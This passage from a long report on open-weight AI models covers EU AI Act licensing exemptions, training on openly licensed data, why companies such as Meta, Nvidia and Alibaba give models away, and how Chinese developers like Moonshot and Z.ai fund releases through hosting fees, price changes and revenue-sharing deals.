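To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, modify and share the model. According to Qiu and colleagues, a developer loses the exemption by monetizing the model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 interpret this fairly leniently and allow developers to sell optional services around a free model. But a license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use, limits the number of users or requires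 some companies to buy a separate license. Llama's 700-million-user limit disqualifies it, and the revenue clauses of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open almost certainly disqualify them too.

DeepSeek V4's MIT License easily meets the Act's licensing condition, and the Act does not require the detailed data information that the Open Source Initiative does. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The rough estimate for V4's main training run is 9.7 × 10²⁴, and the later stages could easily bring the total above that threshold. The exemption will therefore probably help developers of smaller models most.

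The training summary comes closest of anything in the Act to giving contributors something back, since it could tell them whether a developer used their work. So far it gives them little. Under the Commission's template, larger developers need to list only the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken, so a novelist's personal site would rarely appear. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary for the closed model of that name a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, with a usefulness score of 24% for the section on scraped data.

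### Models trained on licensed or documented data

Some developers have tried to avoid the dispute by training on text that is in the public domain or under an open license. In June 2025, a group led by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Toronto released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. The group used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

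The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar training budgets but used unlicensed text. Comma did better on many tests of knowledge and coding and worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because openly licensed text contains few casual blogs and stories. The group also found that Qwen3, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, performed clearly better. At equal scale, then, using only open text lowered performance only slightly, but nobody knows whether enough of it exists to train a model like DeepSeek V4, which was trained on more than sixteen times as many tokens as the larger Comma model.

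Apertus, the Swiss public model, relies on opt-outs instead of open licenses. Its developers removed pages from websites that block AI crawlers, including pages collected before the blocks were in place. Several of them tested the effect of such filtering in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan and colleagues, 2025). Small models trained without these sites learned general knowledge about as well as models trained with them, but excluding major publishers hurt performance in specialist fields such as biomedicine.

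Apertus's developers also tried to keep the model from memorizing passages, which would leave copies in its weights. When scoring the model's predictions during training, they skipped some tokens in each passage, and skipped the same ones each time the passage appeared. The model was therefore never trained to produce a whole passage. The developers report that this greatly reduced word-for-word recall without hurting performance on other tasks.

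Ai2 publishes the training text for its Olmo model but has not licensed all of it. Most of the text comes from the web, and Ai2 offers a tool that searches it for exact matches to the model's answers. Writers can check whether the text includes their work, which Ai2 may have used without asking.

The results could also help either side in court. If models trained on open text are nearly as good, developers have a weaker case for needing copyrighted books, and ROSS's defeat shows the danger of copying for convenience. But authors who claim market dilution would also have a weaker case. Chhabria wrote that judges should compare the market with one in which models had trained without copyrighted books, and if those models could flood the market just as quickly, the copying caused little of the harm.

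### What authors and publishers still object to

Authors and publishers object that they earn nothing from free release. They could ask developers to license their work, and Judge Chhabria dismissed the idea that paying for it would stop AI development. He expected publishers and developers to find a way to license books in bulk.

But paying to license training data is more practical for closed models. A closed developer can share revenue with a publisher, count how often people use the model, and withdraw it when the license runs out. These terms don't work for a developer that publishes its weights, because it earns nothing directly from most users, cannot count them, and cannot withdraw copies they have downloaded. A publisher would probably want one large payment in advance, which would add to development costs that are already hard to recover when rivals can host the same model. Court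 rulings that required licenses could therefore push some developers toward closed models, or toward training on open text.

Publishers also worry about harm that they cannot undo. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but an order against a developer would not reach everyone who had already downloaded the weights. If a court found that a free model had ruined the market for romance novels, the developer could pay damages, but other people could still use their downloaded copies to produce competing novels.

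## Companies that release models to sell something else

A company that gives away a model has to pay for it, and for any licensed training data, out of other income. Meta has advertising, Nvidia has chips, Alibaba and Google have cloud services, IBM has software and consulting, and OpenAI has closed models. All six have published weights, and in each case a free model could plausibly help the business that pays for it. But executives' statements show only what they hoped a release would do, and company accounts seldom show what it earned.

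### Meta's reasons for releasing Llama

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the company's fullest explanation for releasing its models in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so a free release would not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology, as it does on Apple's. Apple decides what apps may do on an iPhone and takes a cut of their sales, and Zuckerberg complained that its rules had kept Meta from building better services.

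Zuckerberg also argued that if many companies used Llama, they would build tools for it and make it run more efficiently, and Meta could use their work. Meta had published its server and data center designs through the Open Compute Project, and suppliers standardized on them, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars. He also expected AI to stay so competitive that releasing one model would not give rivals a large advantage.

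In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that April, Zuckerberg said Meta might eventually spend $100 billion or more on AI, so running its models 10% more efficiently could save it up to $10 billion. Meta's generative AI budget for 2024 was a little over $900 million, not counting computing infrastructure, according to papers unsealed in the authors' lawsuit over Llama. Even a much smaller saving could therefore have paid for a lot of Llama's development.

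The 10% was an illustration, though, and Meta has not published a measured figure. Meta might also have received much of the benefit without releasing anything. Programs such as llama.cpp now run models from many developers, and a technique that speeds up one network often works on others. If another company had released a good model first, outsiders would probably have built similar tools for it.

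### What Llama earned

Meta counted about 350 million downloads of Llama by August 2024 and a billion by March 2025. Those totals include repeat and automated downloads, and they don't measure income. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

Meta collected some money directly from Llama. Zuckerberg told analysts in July 2023 that large cloud companies reselling the model should share their revenue with Meta, though he didn't expect the amount to be large in the near term. The lawsuit papers later confirmed that Meta had such agreements with some hosts. Meta's annual reports don't list this income separately, and it would be hard to spot in the company's total revenue, which was about $201 billion in 2025, with 98% from advertising.

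RedMonk describes Meta's approach as subsidization, since profits from advertising can support a complementary technology. This explains how Meta could afford to train Llama but not why it published the weights. Meta can use a good model to write ads, recommend videos and answer questions in WhatsApp without releasing it. A fair estimate of the return on the release would therefore exclude those benefits and count only what outsiders added, plus any harm that a free Llama did to Meta's competitors. Nobody outside Meta has the data to calculate this, and Meta may not either.

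### Meta becomes a seller of models

Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and RedMonk notes that Meta never published the weights of its largest version, Behemoth. In June, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, Zuckerberg published another letter. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* reported that he now suggested Meta would be careful about what it released openly.

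The first model from Wang's group, Muse Spark, was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later. Meta's releases over the following months were mixed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
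| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, with a promise to publish them |
| August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would publish them |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Open |

Meta had also started selling access to its models through the Meta Model API and had launched a coding agent called Muse Code. This undermined the first reason in the 2024 letter. In the interview with Patel, Zuckerberg had already said that releasing a model would be a harder decision if the model became the product, because Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity.

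### The August essay and Muse Spark Open

On August 10, 2026, Meta launched Muse Glimmer and published a long essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*. Zuckerberg argues that nobody should have a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, and that many competing systems would keep one another in check. He also writes that the United States and its allies should lead in open models, that American companies should be free to learn from other models' outputs, and that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon."

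The essay says little about how Meta would make money from the free models. It promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power, but Meta would run both services itself. PPC Land, a site that covers digital marketing, found no mention of advertising in the essay's 6,542 words. Nolan offers some commercial motives that the essay leaves out. Recent Meta models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and open releases could help the company regain momentum, reassure investors and win political support.

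Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It took more than nine weeks. By then Meta had launched version 1.3 and refused to make the same promise for it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced closed model, a few days earlier. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

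Kitson contrasts this policy with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions are compatible, because a company can let people use a model without publishing its weights. But people will use Muse Wonder on Meta's terms and servers, and the essay's case for spreading power widely seems to apply to that model too.

Releasing Muse Spark Open probably cost Meta little in lost sales. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks it as the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Customers who wanted a free model could already download a better one. Lambert puts Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google, so Meta held back the model it could charge the most for.

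Meta can also earn money from Muse Spark Open itself. Hosts need an agreement with Meta once their revenue passes the license's threshold, so some free users will become paying ones. Lambert says developers set these thresholds to make revenue-sharing deals with hosts. Meta sought a share from the largest cloud companies with Llama, and this license extends that approach to much smaller businesses. Lambert doubts the license is worth the trouble. He expects many companies to ignore it and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, and he thinks a complicated license is an unnecessary risk for a lab trying to win users back.

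### A discount in exchange for data

Meta also charges less to customers who let it train its models on what they send and on the model's replies. *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a page from Vercel, which resells access to models, describes this tier as having the same weights and abilities as the standard version at a substantially lower price per token.

Customers may share more data than they intend. Vercel warns that a coding agent can read terminal output, generated files and neighboring folders as well as the prompt. It advises customers to keep clients' code, personal data and unreleased product ideas on the standard tier, and to limit which folders the agent can access.

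A free release can't provide this kind of data. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open on their own machines sends nothing to Meta, and a host that sees its customers' prompts has no obvious reason to pass them on. Meta can learn from the fine-tuned versions that people publish, as Jamison and Yu would expect, but it can't see the ordinary tasks on which a downloaded copy fails. By offering the discount, Meta is in effect paying for a record of those tasks.

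The release may also make that data more expensive for Meta, because a company that wants a low price without sharing its work can now rent Muse Spark Open from another host. The cheaper that host is, the bigger the discount Meta has to offer.

### Nvidia sells the chips

Nvidia supports free AI models because it makes most of the chips that train and run large ones. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI* explains that a cheaper model brings in more users and applications, all of which need computing power. Nvidia benefits no matter which company developed the model, even if that company is Chinese.

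Nvidia's lobbying fits this explanation. In late July 2026, senior US officials floated banning American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, according to RedMonk, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. IBM, Microsoft and Dell were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI signed a day later. RedMonk does not name Anthropic, which publishes no weights of its leading models, in either group.

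Nvidia also trains its own family of open models, Nemotron. In Meta's comparison, which Riley reports, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while Muse Spark Open scored 61.8. Nemotron is still useful to Nvidia, which can design the models around its own chips, publish the software that trained them, and show customers how to build something similar. Nvidia also adapts other developers' models to its chips. It published a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Max in a number format that its newest chips process directly.

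Some rough arithmetic shows why this could easily pay. Suppose Nvidia spent $1 billion a year on open models (an invented figure). Nvidia keeps about 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so the program would break even if it led to about $1.4 billion in extra sales. That is less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, which was about $216 billion.

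Nobody can confirm it from the accounts, because revenue grew by about 65% that year and an effect of less than one percentage point would be too small to detect. The accounts are evidence against investors' fear, after DeepSeek released R1, that cheap open models would reduce demand for chips. They don't show that open models increased demand, because closed developers and cloud companies were buying enormous numbers of chips at the same time.

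A free model can also help Nvidia's competitors. Meta released Muse Spark Open with optimizations for AMD, Apple and Intel chips as well as Nvidia's, and promoted it for use on Apple desktops. Nvidia protects itself against this by keeping closed its chip designs and most of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run code on its chips.

### Alibaba sells the servers

Alibaba expects free Qwen models to lead to more AI applications, and those applications to need servers. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said publicly, in roughly these terms, that the company gives the models away and earns its money from cloud computing. As in the earlier worked example, the result depends on the share of new users who rent computers from Alibaba.

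That share probably varies widely between countries. Alibaba has about a third of China's cloud market but only a few percent of the world's. A Chinese retailer that adopts Qwen might well run it on Alibaba's servers. A German or American retailer would more likely use Amazon, Microsoft or a specialist host, and Alibaba would earn nothing from it under a permissive license. The hosting clause in Qwen3.8-Max's license gives Alibaba a way to earn something from these customers.

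Alibaba's financial reports are consistent with the strategy. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, its cloud revenue rose 34% to 39.8 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion), and its revenue from AI products more than doubled from a year earlier for the ninth quarter in a row. But those figures include what customers pay for closed versions of Qwen and for servers on which they run other developers' models, and demand for AI computing was growing nearly everywhere. A better test would compare later spending on Alibaba's cloud by customers who started with a downloaded Qwen model and by similar customers who didn't. Alibaba could run that comparison on its own records, but it has not published one.

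Alibaba may not need to recover the full cost from customers. RedMonk reports that the Chinese government treats open-weight models as part of its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and helps fund companies such as Alibaba, including through an $8 billion state investment fund. This support makes it harder to tell whether releasing models would make sense on commercial grounds alone.

Alibaba has been inconsistent about releasing the weights of its best models. It withheld those of earlier Max models, then published those of a reduced version of Qwen3.8-Max. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. The small Qwen models remain free, and they are the ones people can run without renting a large server.

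### IBM sells software and advice

IBM's Granite models are small, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and companies often run them on their own premises for specific tasks. IBM publishes them under Apache 2.0 and sells software to manage them and consulting to help clients use them. RedMonk suggests that a client who relies on Granite is more closely tied to IBM than one who relies on another company's model. Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019, made money from free software in much the same way.

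IBM also sells protection from the legal risks of a free model. A downloaded copy of Granite comes without a warranty, but IBM promises to cover certain copyright claims over the model's output for customers who use it through watsonx, IBM's paid AI platform. A bank's lawyers might care more about that promise than about the model's score on a coding test. A rival host can't match the promise for free, because it knows less about the training data than IBM does.

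IBM publishes a figure for its AI business, but it doesn't show how many clients came because Granite was free. IBM's generative AI "book of business", counted since 2023, had passed $12.5 billion by the end of 2025. This total combines software sales with consulting contracts that clients have signed but not yet fully paid for, and consulting makes up most of it. IBM's consultants also work with other developers' models, including closed ones. The figure does support half of IBM's reasoning, that companies will pay for help with AI.

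IBM keeps much of its commercial software closed, but it doesn't reserve a stronger Granite model for paying customers. In this respect it is more like Nvidia than Google.

### Google and OpenAI give away their smaller models

Google and OpenAI sell access to closed flagship models, so releasing a free model of the same quality would reduce their own sales. They avoid this by releasing smaller models. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, and Google has never published the weights of Gemini, its leading family. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on a single high-end Nvidia chip.

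A small free model can reach people who would not have paid for the large one. A phone maker may need a model that works offline, and a hospital may refuse to send records to outside servers. A programmer who learns to use Gemma at home may later choose Google's cloud at work. Like a free sample, this strategy works best when the model is good enough to be useful but leaves plenty of reasons to upgrade. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it told developers who wanted image input or built-in tools that its paid service was still the better choice.

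The timing of the gpt-oss release also limited what OpenAI gave up. The company said the larger version reasoned about as well as o4-mini, one of its paid models at the time. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini in ChatGPT.

These models may also cost far less to make than the flagships. RedMonk points out that Google makes Gemma by distillation from Gemini, so Google has already paid for the most expensive part. Meta made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark in the same way. If a company has already spent billions on a large model that it sells, a small one can add little to the bill, so a modest benefit would cover the extra cost.

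There is very little direct evidence of that benefit. Google's cloud revenue rose 36% in 2025, to $58.7 billion, but that figure includes everything from data storage to Gemini, and Google doesn't report how many Gemma users became customers. OpenAI is a private company and publishes no accounts that would show the benefit. Both companies could have had other motives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2025 that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and by then developers worldwide were trying DeepSeek.

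### Would anyone give away a model that cost billions?

Amazon benefits from open models that other companies release. When DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, Amazon quickly offered it to customers and used the excitement to promote its cloud, Fortune (2025) reported. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Amazon could sell an OpenAI model for the first time, because OpenAI's closed models were available on Microsoft's cloud but not Amazon's. By July 2026, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, was describing a shift among companies toward cheaper open models, according to Fortune (2026).

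Garman has praised these models himself, saying in CMSWire's interview *AWS CEO Matt Garman* that no single model is best at everything and that open weights are valuable to customers who want to fine-tune a model on their own data. This is consistent with his advice, because Amazon earns money by hosting free models that other companies paid to train and so has little reason to add one of its own. But if every company followed that advice, Amazon would have no free models to host.

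He also assumes that the model is what the company wants to sell. It isn't for Nvidia and IBM, which publish their best models, and it wasn't for Meta in 2024, when the company gave away the largest Llama it had finished. Google, OpenAI and, since 2026, Meta all sell access to their models and, much as Garman would expect, give away models that are smaller or older than the ones they charge for.

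Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max is the clearest exception among these six companies. Alibaba published the weights of the largest version even though it was selling access to the model. But it held back some of the model's abilities, required large hosts to negotiate, and kept the next Max model closed.

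## Companies whose main product is the released model

Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba can lose money on a free model and make it up in their other businesses. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have no comparable businesses, so they are the hardest test of the claim that selling services can fund open-weight models. The four Chinese companies' sales grew very fast in 2026, but Z.ai's losses grew too, and Moonshot raised far more from investors than it collected from customers.

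### What customers pay

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have to publish results. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private, so their figures come from press reports. Most of the numbers below come from 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an article about Moonshot's plan to list. Moonshot's figure comes from 光锥智能's *AI变天，Kimi怎么补齐“月之暗面”？* (2026).

| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Annualized sales, August 2026 |
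|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan, January–June | $1.6 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million (about 786 million yuan), January–June | Over $800 million |
| DeepSeek | About 475 million yuan, January–July | Not reported |
| Moonshot | Not reported | Over $1 billion |

The last column is much less reliable than the middle one. Companies call this figure ARR, which can mean either recurring income, such as subscriptions, or total sales from a recent period scaled up to a year. LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. Z.ai's August figure works out at about $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the first half of the year (roughly $142 million). This is possible because Z.ai was growing quickly over the summer, but only its second-half accounts can confirm it. 光锥智能 gives a higher August figure of $2 billion.

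Z.ai's main source of revenue changed within a year. In 2025, 74% of its 724 million yuan in revenue came from installing models on customers' own servers, according to 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, 钛媒体's *免费的代价* reports, 86.5% came from paid access to models on Z.ai's servers. Z.ai supplies the computers for this access, whereas customers with private installations usually provide their own. Z.ai's net loss grew by 85%, and 光锥智能 reports that computing costs absorbed most of the revenue.

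Z.ai's prospectus shows that the company spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, mostly on computing. That was seven times its revenue. It lost about 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. If the 85% increase in its loss uses the same measure, the loss a year later was about 4.4 billion yuan, more than four times revenue.

MiniMax is a less direct test because many of its customers pay for an app. According to its prospectus, it had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and 71% came from consumer products such as Talkie, an app for chatting with fictional characters. It spent about $180 million on research and development over the same period. Its net loss was $512 million, but much of that was an accounting effect of its rising share value, and the loss without such items was about $186 million. MiniMax also builds models to order.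 In September 2026 HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic model that it had commissioned from MiniMax.

DeepSeek is the best known of the four but earned about half as much in seven months as Z.ai did in six. DeepSeek's seven-month revenue was still about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to a report in The Information that LatePost cites.

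钛媒体 reports that Moonshot's annualized sales passed $100 million in March and reached $300 million in June, with paid access to its models accounting for over 70%. Most of the rest presumably comes from subscriptions to its Kimi apps. In September, Moonshot added a service in which five partner companies install and adapt its models for businesses. It has not published its losses or research spending, but would have to if it listed on a stock exchange.

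Mistral relies more on large contracts. The shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to pay it €100 million over five years, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $400 million. Many of its customers are European companies and public bodies that want to keep their data off American clouds. They pay for installation, support and a European supplier, which another host can't provide just by downloading the weights.

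### How other hosts undercut the developer

Other hosts can charge less than the developer because they don't have to pay for training. Suppose the computing to serve a certain amount of text costs $6, and the developer charges $10 so that $4 can go toward training. If another host charges $7 and the developer matches that price, the developer has only $1 left for training, so it must sell four times as much to cover the same training costs.

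AWS, the largest cloud company, already hosts these models. Its *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists models from Mistral, MiniMax and Moonshot, and *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) adds newer ones from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot. Until K3, the public licenses of Chinese models usually did not require a cloud company to share what it earned from them, according to 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026).

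Not every company that sells a model undercuts its developer. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* separates resellers from true hosts. A reseller passes each request to Moonshot or another provider and keeps the difference in price, so Moonshot may still make the underlying sale. A host such as DigitalOcean chooses the hardware, adapts the software, tests the result against Moonshot's benchmarks and pays for every token itself.

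The developer may also have higher running costs than the host. According to 光锥智能, Moonshot has rented much of its computing power from cloud companies and only began buying more of its own after K3. So when it competes with Amazon, it may have to cover another cloud company's profit margin as well as its own training costs.

Independent hosts in China are still small. SiliconFlow, the largest of them, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to its prospectus, which 虎嗅网 cites. It could have hosted K3 without coming near the license's $20 million limit. The Chinese companies with enough customers to take substantial business from a developer are mostly big cloud providers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance.

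### Price rises and lower running costs

DeepSeek has kept the MIT License and relies on running its models more cheaply than anyone else. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, quoted by 虎嗅网, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek sets prices to earn back its investment in ten months and that outside hosts cannot match its costs. He also argued that few companies would assemble the engineers needed to run the model as efficiently.

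In 2025, DeepSeek published some evidence that its running costs were low. Over 24 hours that February, the computing power used to serve its models would have cost $87,072 at an assumed rental price. If DeepSeek had charged its R1 price for every token, it would have taken in $562,027. Its revenue was much lower because its chat app was free and it gave discounts at night. The calculation also left out training and staff costs, but it suggests that running a popular model can be profitable even if the company as a whole loses money.

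On August 13, 2026, DeepSeek released new V4 weights and raised the peak-hour price of its own service from 6 yuan to 27 per million output tokens. The weights are free, so customers who pay this price are paying for speed and reliability. The increase also helps rivals that host the same model. A host that spends 10 yuan on computing per million output tokens would have lost 4 yuan by matching the old price but can make 17 by matching the new one. DeepSeek's lower costs protect it from these rivals only if it keeps its prices close to those costs.

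Z.ai raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage grew by 400%. If customers kept buying the same mix of services, revenue from those services rose about ninefold. This is good evidence that a developer can charge more while giving away models. It doesn't show that customers ignore price, because Z.ai was also releasing better models while demand for coding agents was growing everywhere. Usage might have grown faster without the price increase.

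Z.ai has also cut its costs. The company says the cost of serving a token fell by 80% between the start of 2026 and late summer, partly through its work on Chinese chips, 光锥智能 reports. It spends some of those savings on attracting users. In August it offered an unnamed model for free on OpenRouter and a coding platform for six days, and paid for all the computing. More than 500,000 people used the model over 13 million sessions. Z.ai then revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the weights under the MIT License.

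钛媒体 attributes Z.ai's free release to the income from its own service. Every free copy advertises that service, so Z.ai can tolerate other hosts as long as enough developers eventually become its customers. That depends on customers preferring Z.ai to a cheaper host running the same weights. A Chinese company may be likely to do so, but an American bank that already has a contract with Amazon has little reason to open an account with Z.ai.

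### Moonshot runs out of computing power

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to Interconnected. The company released the weights of later models, which helped it find users abroad, but by July 2026 it had more customers than it could serve.

Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on July 16. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because requests had nearly used up its server capacity, though it kept serving existing subscribers and business customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) links the capacity shortage to US export controls, which have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022.

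Moonshot may have saved money by turning subscribers away. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026) estimates that one day of heavy use could cost Moonshot more in computing than the 59 yuan a subscriber paid for a month. When a developer charges a flat fee, it loses more money as these subscribers use the product more. Business customers who pay per token don't cause this problem.

Moonshot was the only company selling K3 for the eleven days before it published the weights on July 27. A delay like this lets a developer charge early customers without competition while keeping its promise to release the model. But Moonshot couldn't take full advantage because it was refusing new subscribers for most of that time. A longer delay would have been worth more to a company with spare servers.

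Other hosts therefore helped Moonshot as well as competing with it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that a release lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in." If Moonshot has no spare servers, a sale by Together AI or DigitalOcean doesn't take a sale away from it, and the license allowed Moonshot to ask for part of the proceeds.

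### Moonshot's deals with hosts

Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, announced on July 20 that it would share token revenue with Moonshot, but did not give the percentage. Together AI announced a partnership in late July and serves K3 from its own American data centers. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed to Reuters that the company had a commercial agreement, which he said included technical help and early access to the next model. A host that pays for such an agreement gets these benefits as well as permission to use a model it can already download.

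Microsoft's customers also had access to K3 before Microsoft had a reported deal of its own. By July 30, they could use it on Microsoft's Foundry platform through the host Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

On August 26, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3-related services. It cited three people familiar with the talks, which were at an early stage. The companies had not settled how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot needs an accurate count to know what it is owed, but a cloud company cannot simply show it customers' records.

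At least one of the talks seems to have ended in a deal. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, in September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported on September 21 that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect and that Alibaba's cloud business had made a similar one. The report gives no percentage, so Amazon may have agreed to much less than 30%. It describes talks with several foreign clouds as ongoing and mentions no finished agreement with Microsoft or Google.

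A few weeks before the Amazon deal, 虎嗅网 concluded that the new licenses had so far given developers a chance to negotiate, but no significant income visible in published accounts.

### What 30% of $100 is worth

Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3 through a cloud company, which spends $60 on computing to run the model. The $60 is an assumption, since cloud companies don't publish this cost. If Moonshot gets 30% of gross revenue, it receives $30 and the cloud company keeps $10 after paying for computing. If the two companies subtract the computing cost first, Moonshot gets 30% of the remaining $40, or $12, and the cloud company keeps $28.

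| Computing cost | Basis of the 30% share | Moonshot gets | Cloud company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Gross revenue | $30 | $10 |
| $60 | Revenue after computing | $12 | $28 |
| $75 | Gross revenue | $30 | –$5 |
| $75 | Revenue after computing | $7.50 | $17.50 |

With a gross share, the cloud company loses money if computing costs more than $70, while Moonshot's income stays the same. A share after costs avoids this, but the two companies could then argue about those costs, because the cloud company calculates them itself. For instance, it could assume that its chips wear out quickly, which would make the remaining revenue look smaller.

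Whether the fee is a share of gross revenue or of revenue after computing costs also affects prices. A host with $60 in computing costs and no fee breaks even by charging $60. With a 30% gross share, it has to charge about $86, because it keeps only 70 cents of each dollar. A share of revenue after computing costs leaves the break-even price at $60, since nothing is left to share at that price. Moonshot has reason to prefer the gross share because it earns more per sale and hosts find it harder to undercut its own service. Customers would be better off if the fee were a share of revenue after computing costs.

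Large cloud contracts make the $100 uncertain. 腾讯科技 explains that Amazon and Microsoft often sell a client many products together at a discount, and K3 may be a small part of a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. If the cloud company gives 20% off everything, the customer pays $80 for the same tokens. Moonshot's gross share falls to $24, and the cloud company loses $4 on K3. The cloud company may accept that loss to keep a client who also pays for storage and databases, or it could assign most of the discount to K3 and pay Moonshot less.

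If Moonshot served the customer itself for the same $60, it would keep $40. A share of revenue before costs would therefore earn it three-quarters as much without using its own servers. That is an excellent deal when its servers are full and a decent one when they have spare capacity. A share after costs is worth less than a third of a direct sale, so Moonshot would want to be sure that the customer would not have bought from it directly.

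Outside clouds would have to sell a lot of Kimi services for the fees to pay for frontier research. 腾讯科技 calculates that if they sold $1 billion a year, a 30% share would bring in $300 million. For the fees to match Moonshot's annualized sales in August, the clouds would have to sell about $3.3 billion a year.

Few observers expect the 30% share to last. Guo Tao, an investor quoted in 中国新闻周刊, calls it more of an opening position than a likely result, because the big clouds have customers, computers and plenty of other models to sell. They can host DeepSeek V4 without paying anyone. Moonshot can ask for a high share while K3 is clearly better than the free alternatives, but that lead might last only months. Moonshot could also lose its income from American hosts if the US puts it on a trade blacklist, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July he might do.

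### Investors and stock markets

Investors cover much of the spending that these companies' sales don't. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May 2026 and another $3.5 billion in July, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. At August's rate of sales, Moonshot would need more than five years to take in as much from customers as it raised in those two rounds.

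At the end of 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company had over 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list. By early September 2026, it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Estimates of the amount it wants to raise range from $3 billion, in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), to $5 billion, in Constantin's *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026). In October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* that the listing would probably take place in the first quarter of 2027.

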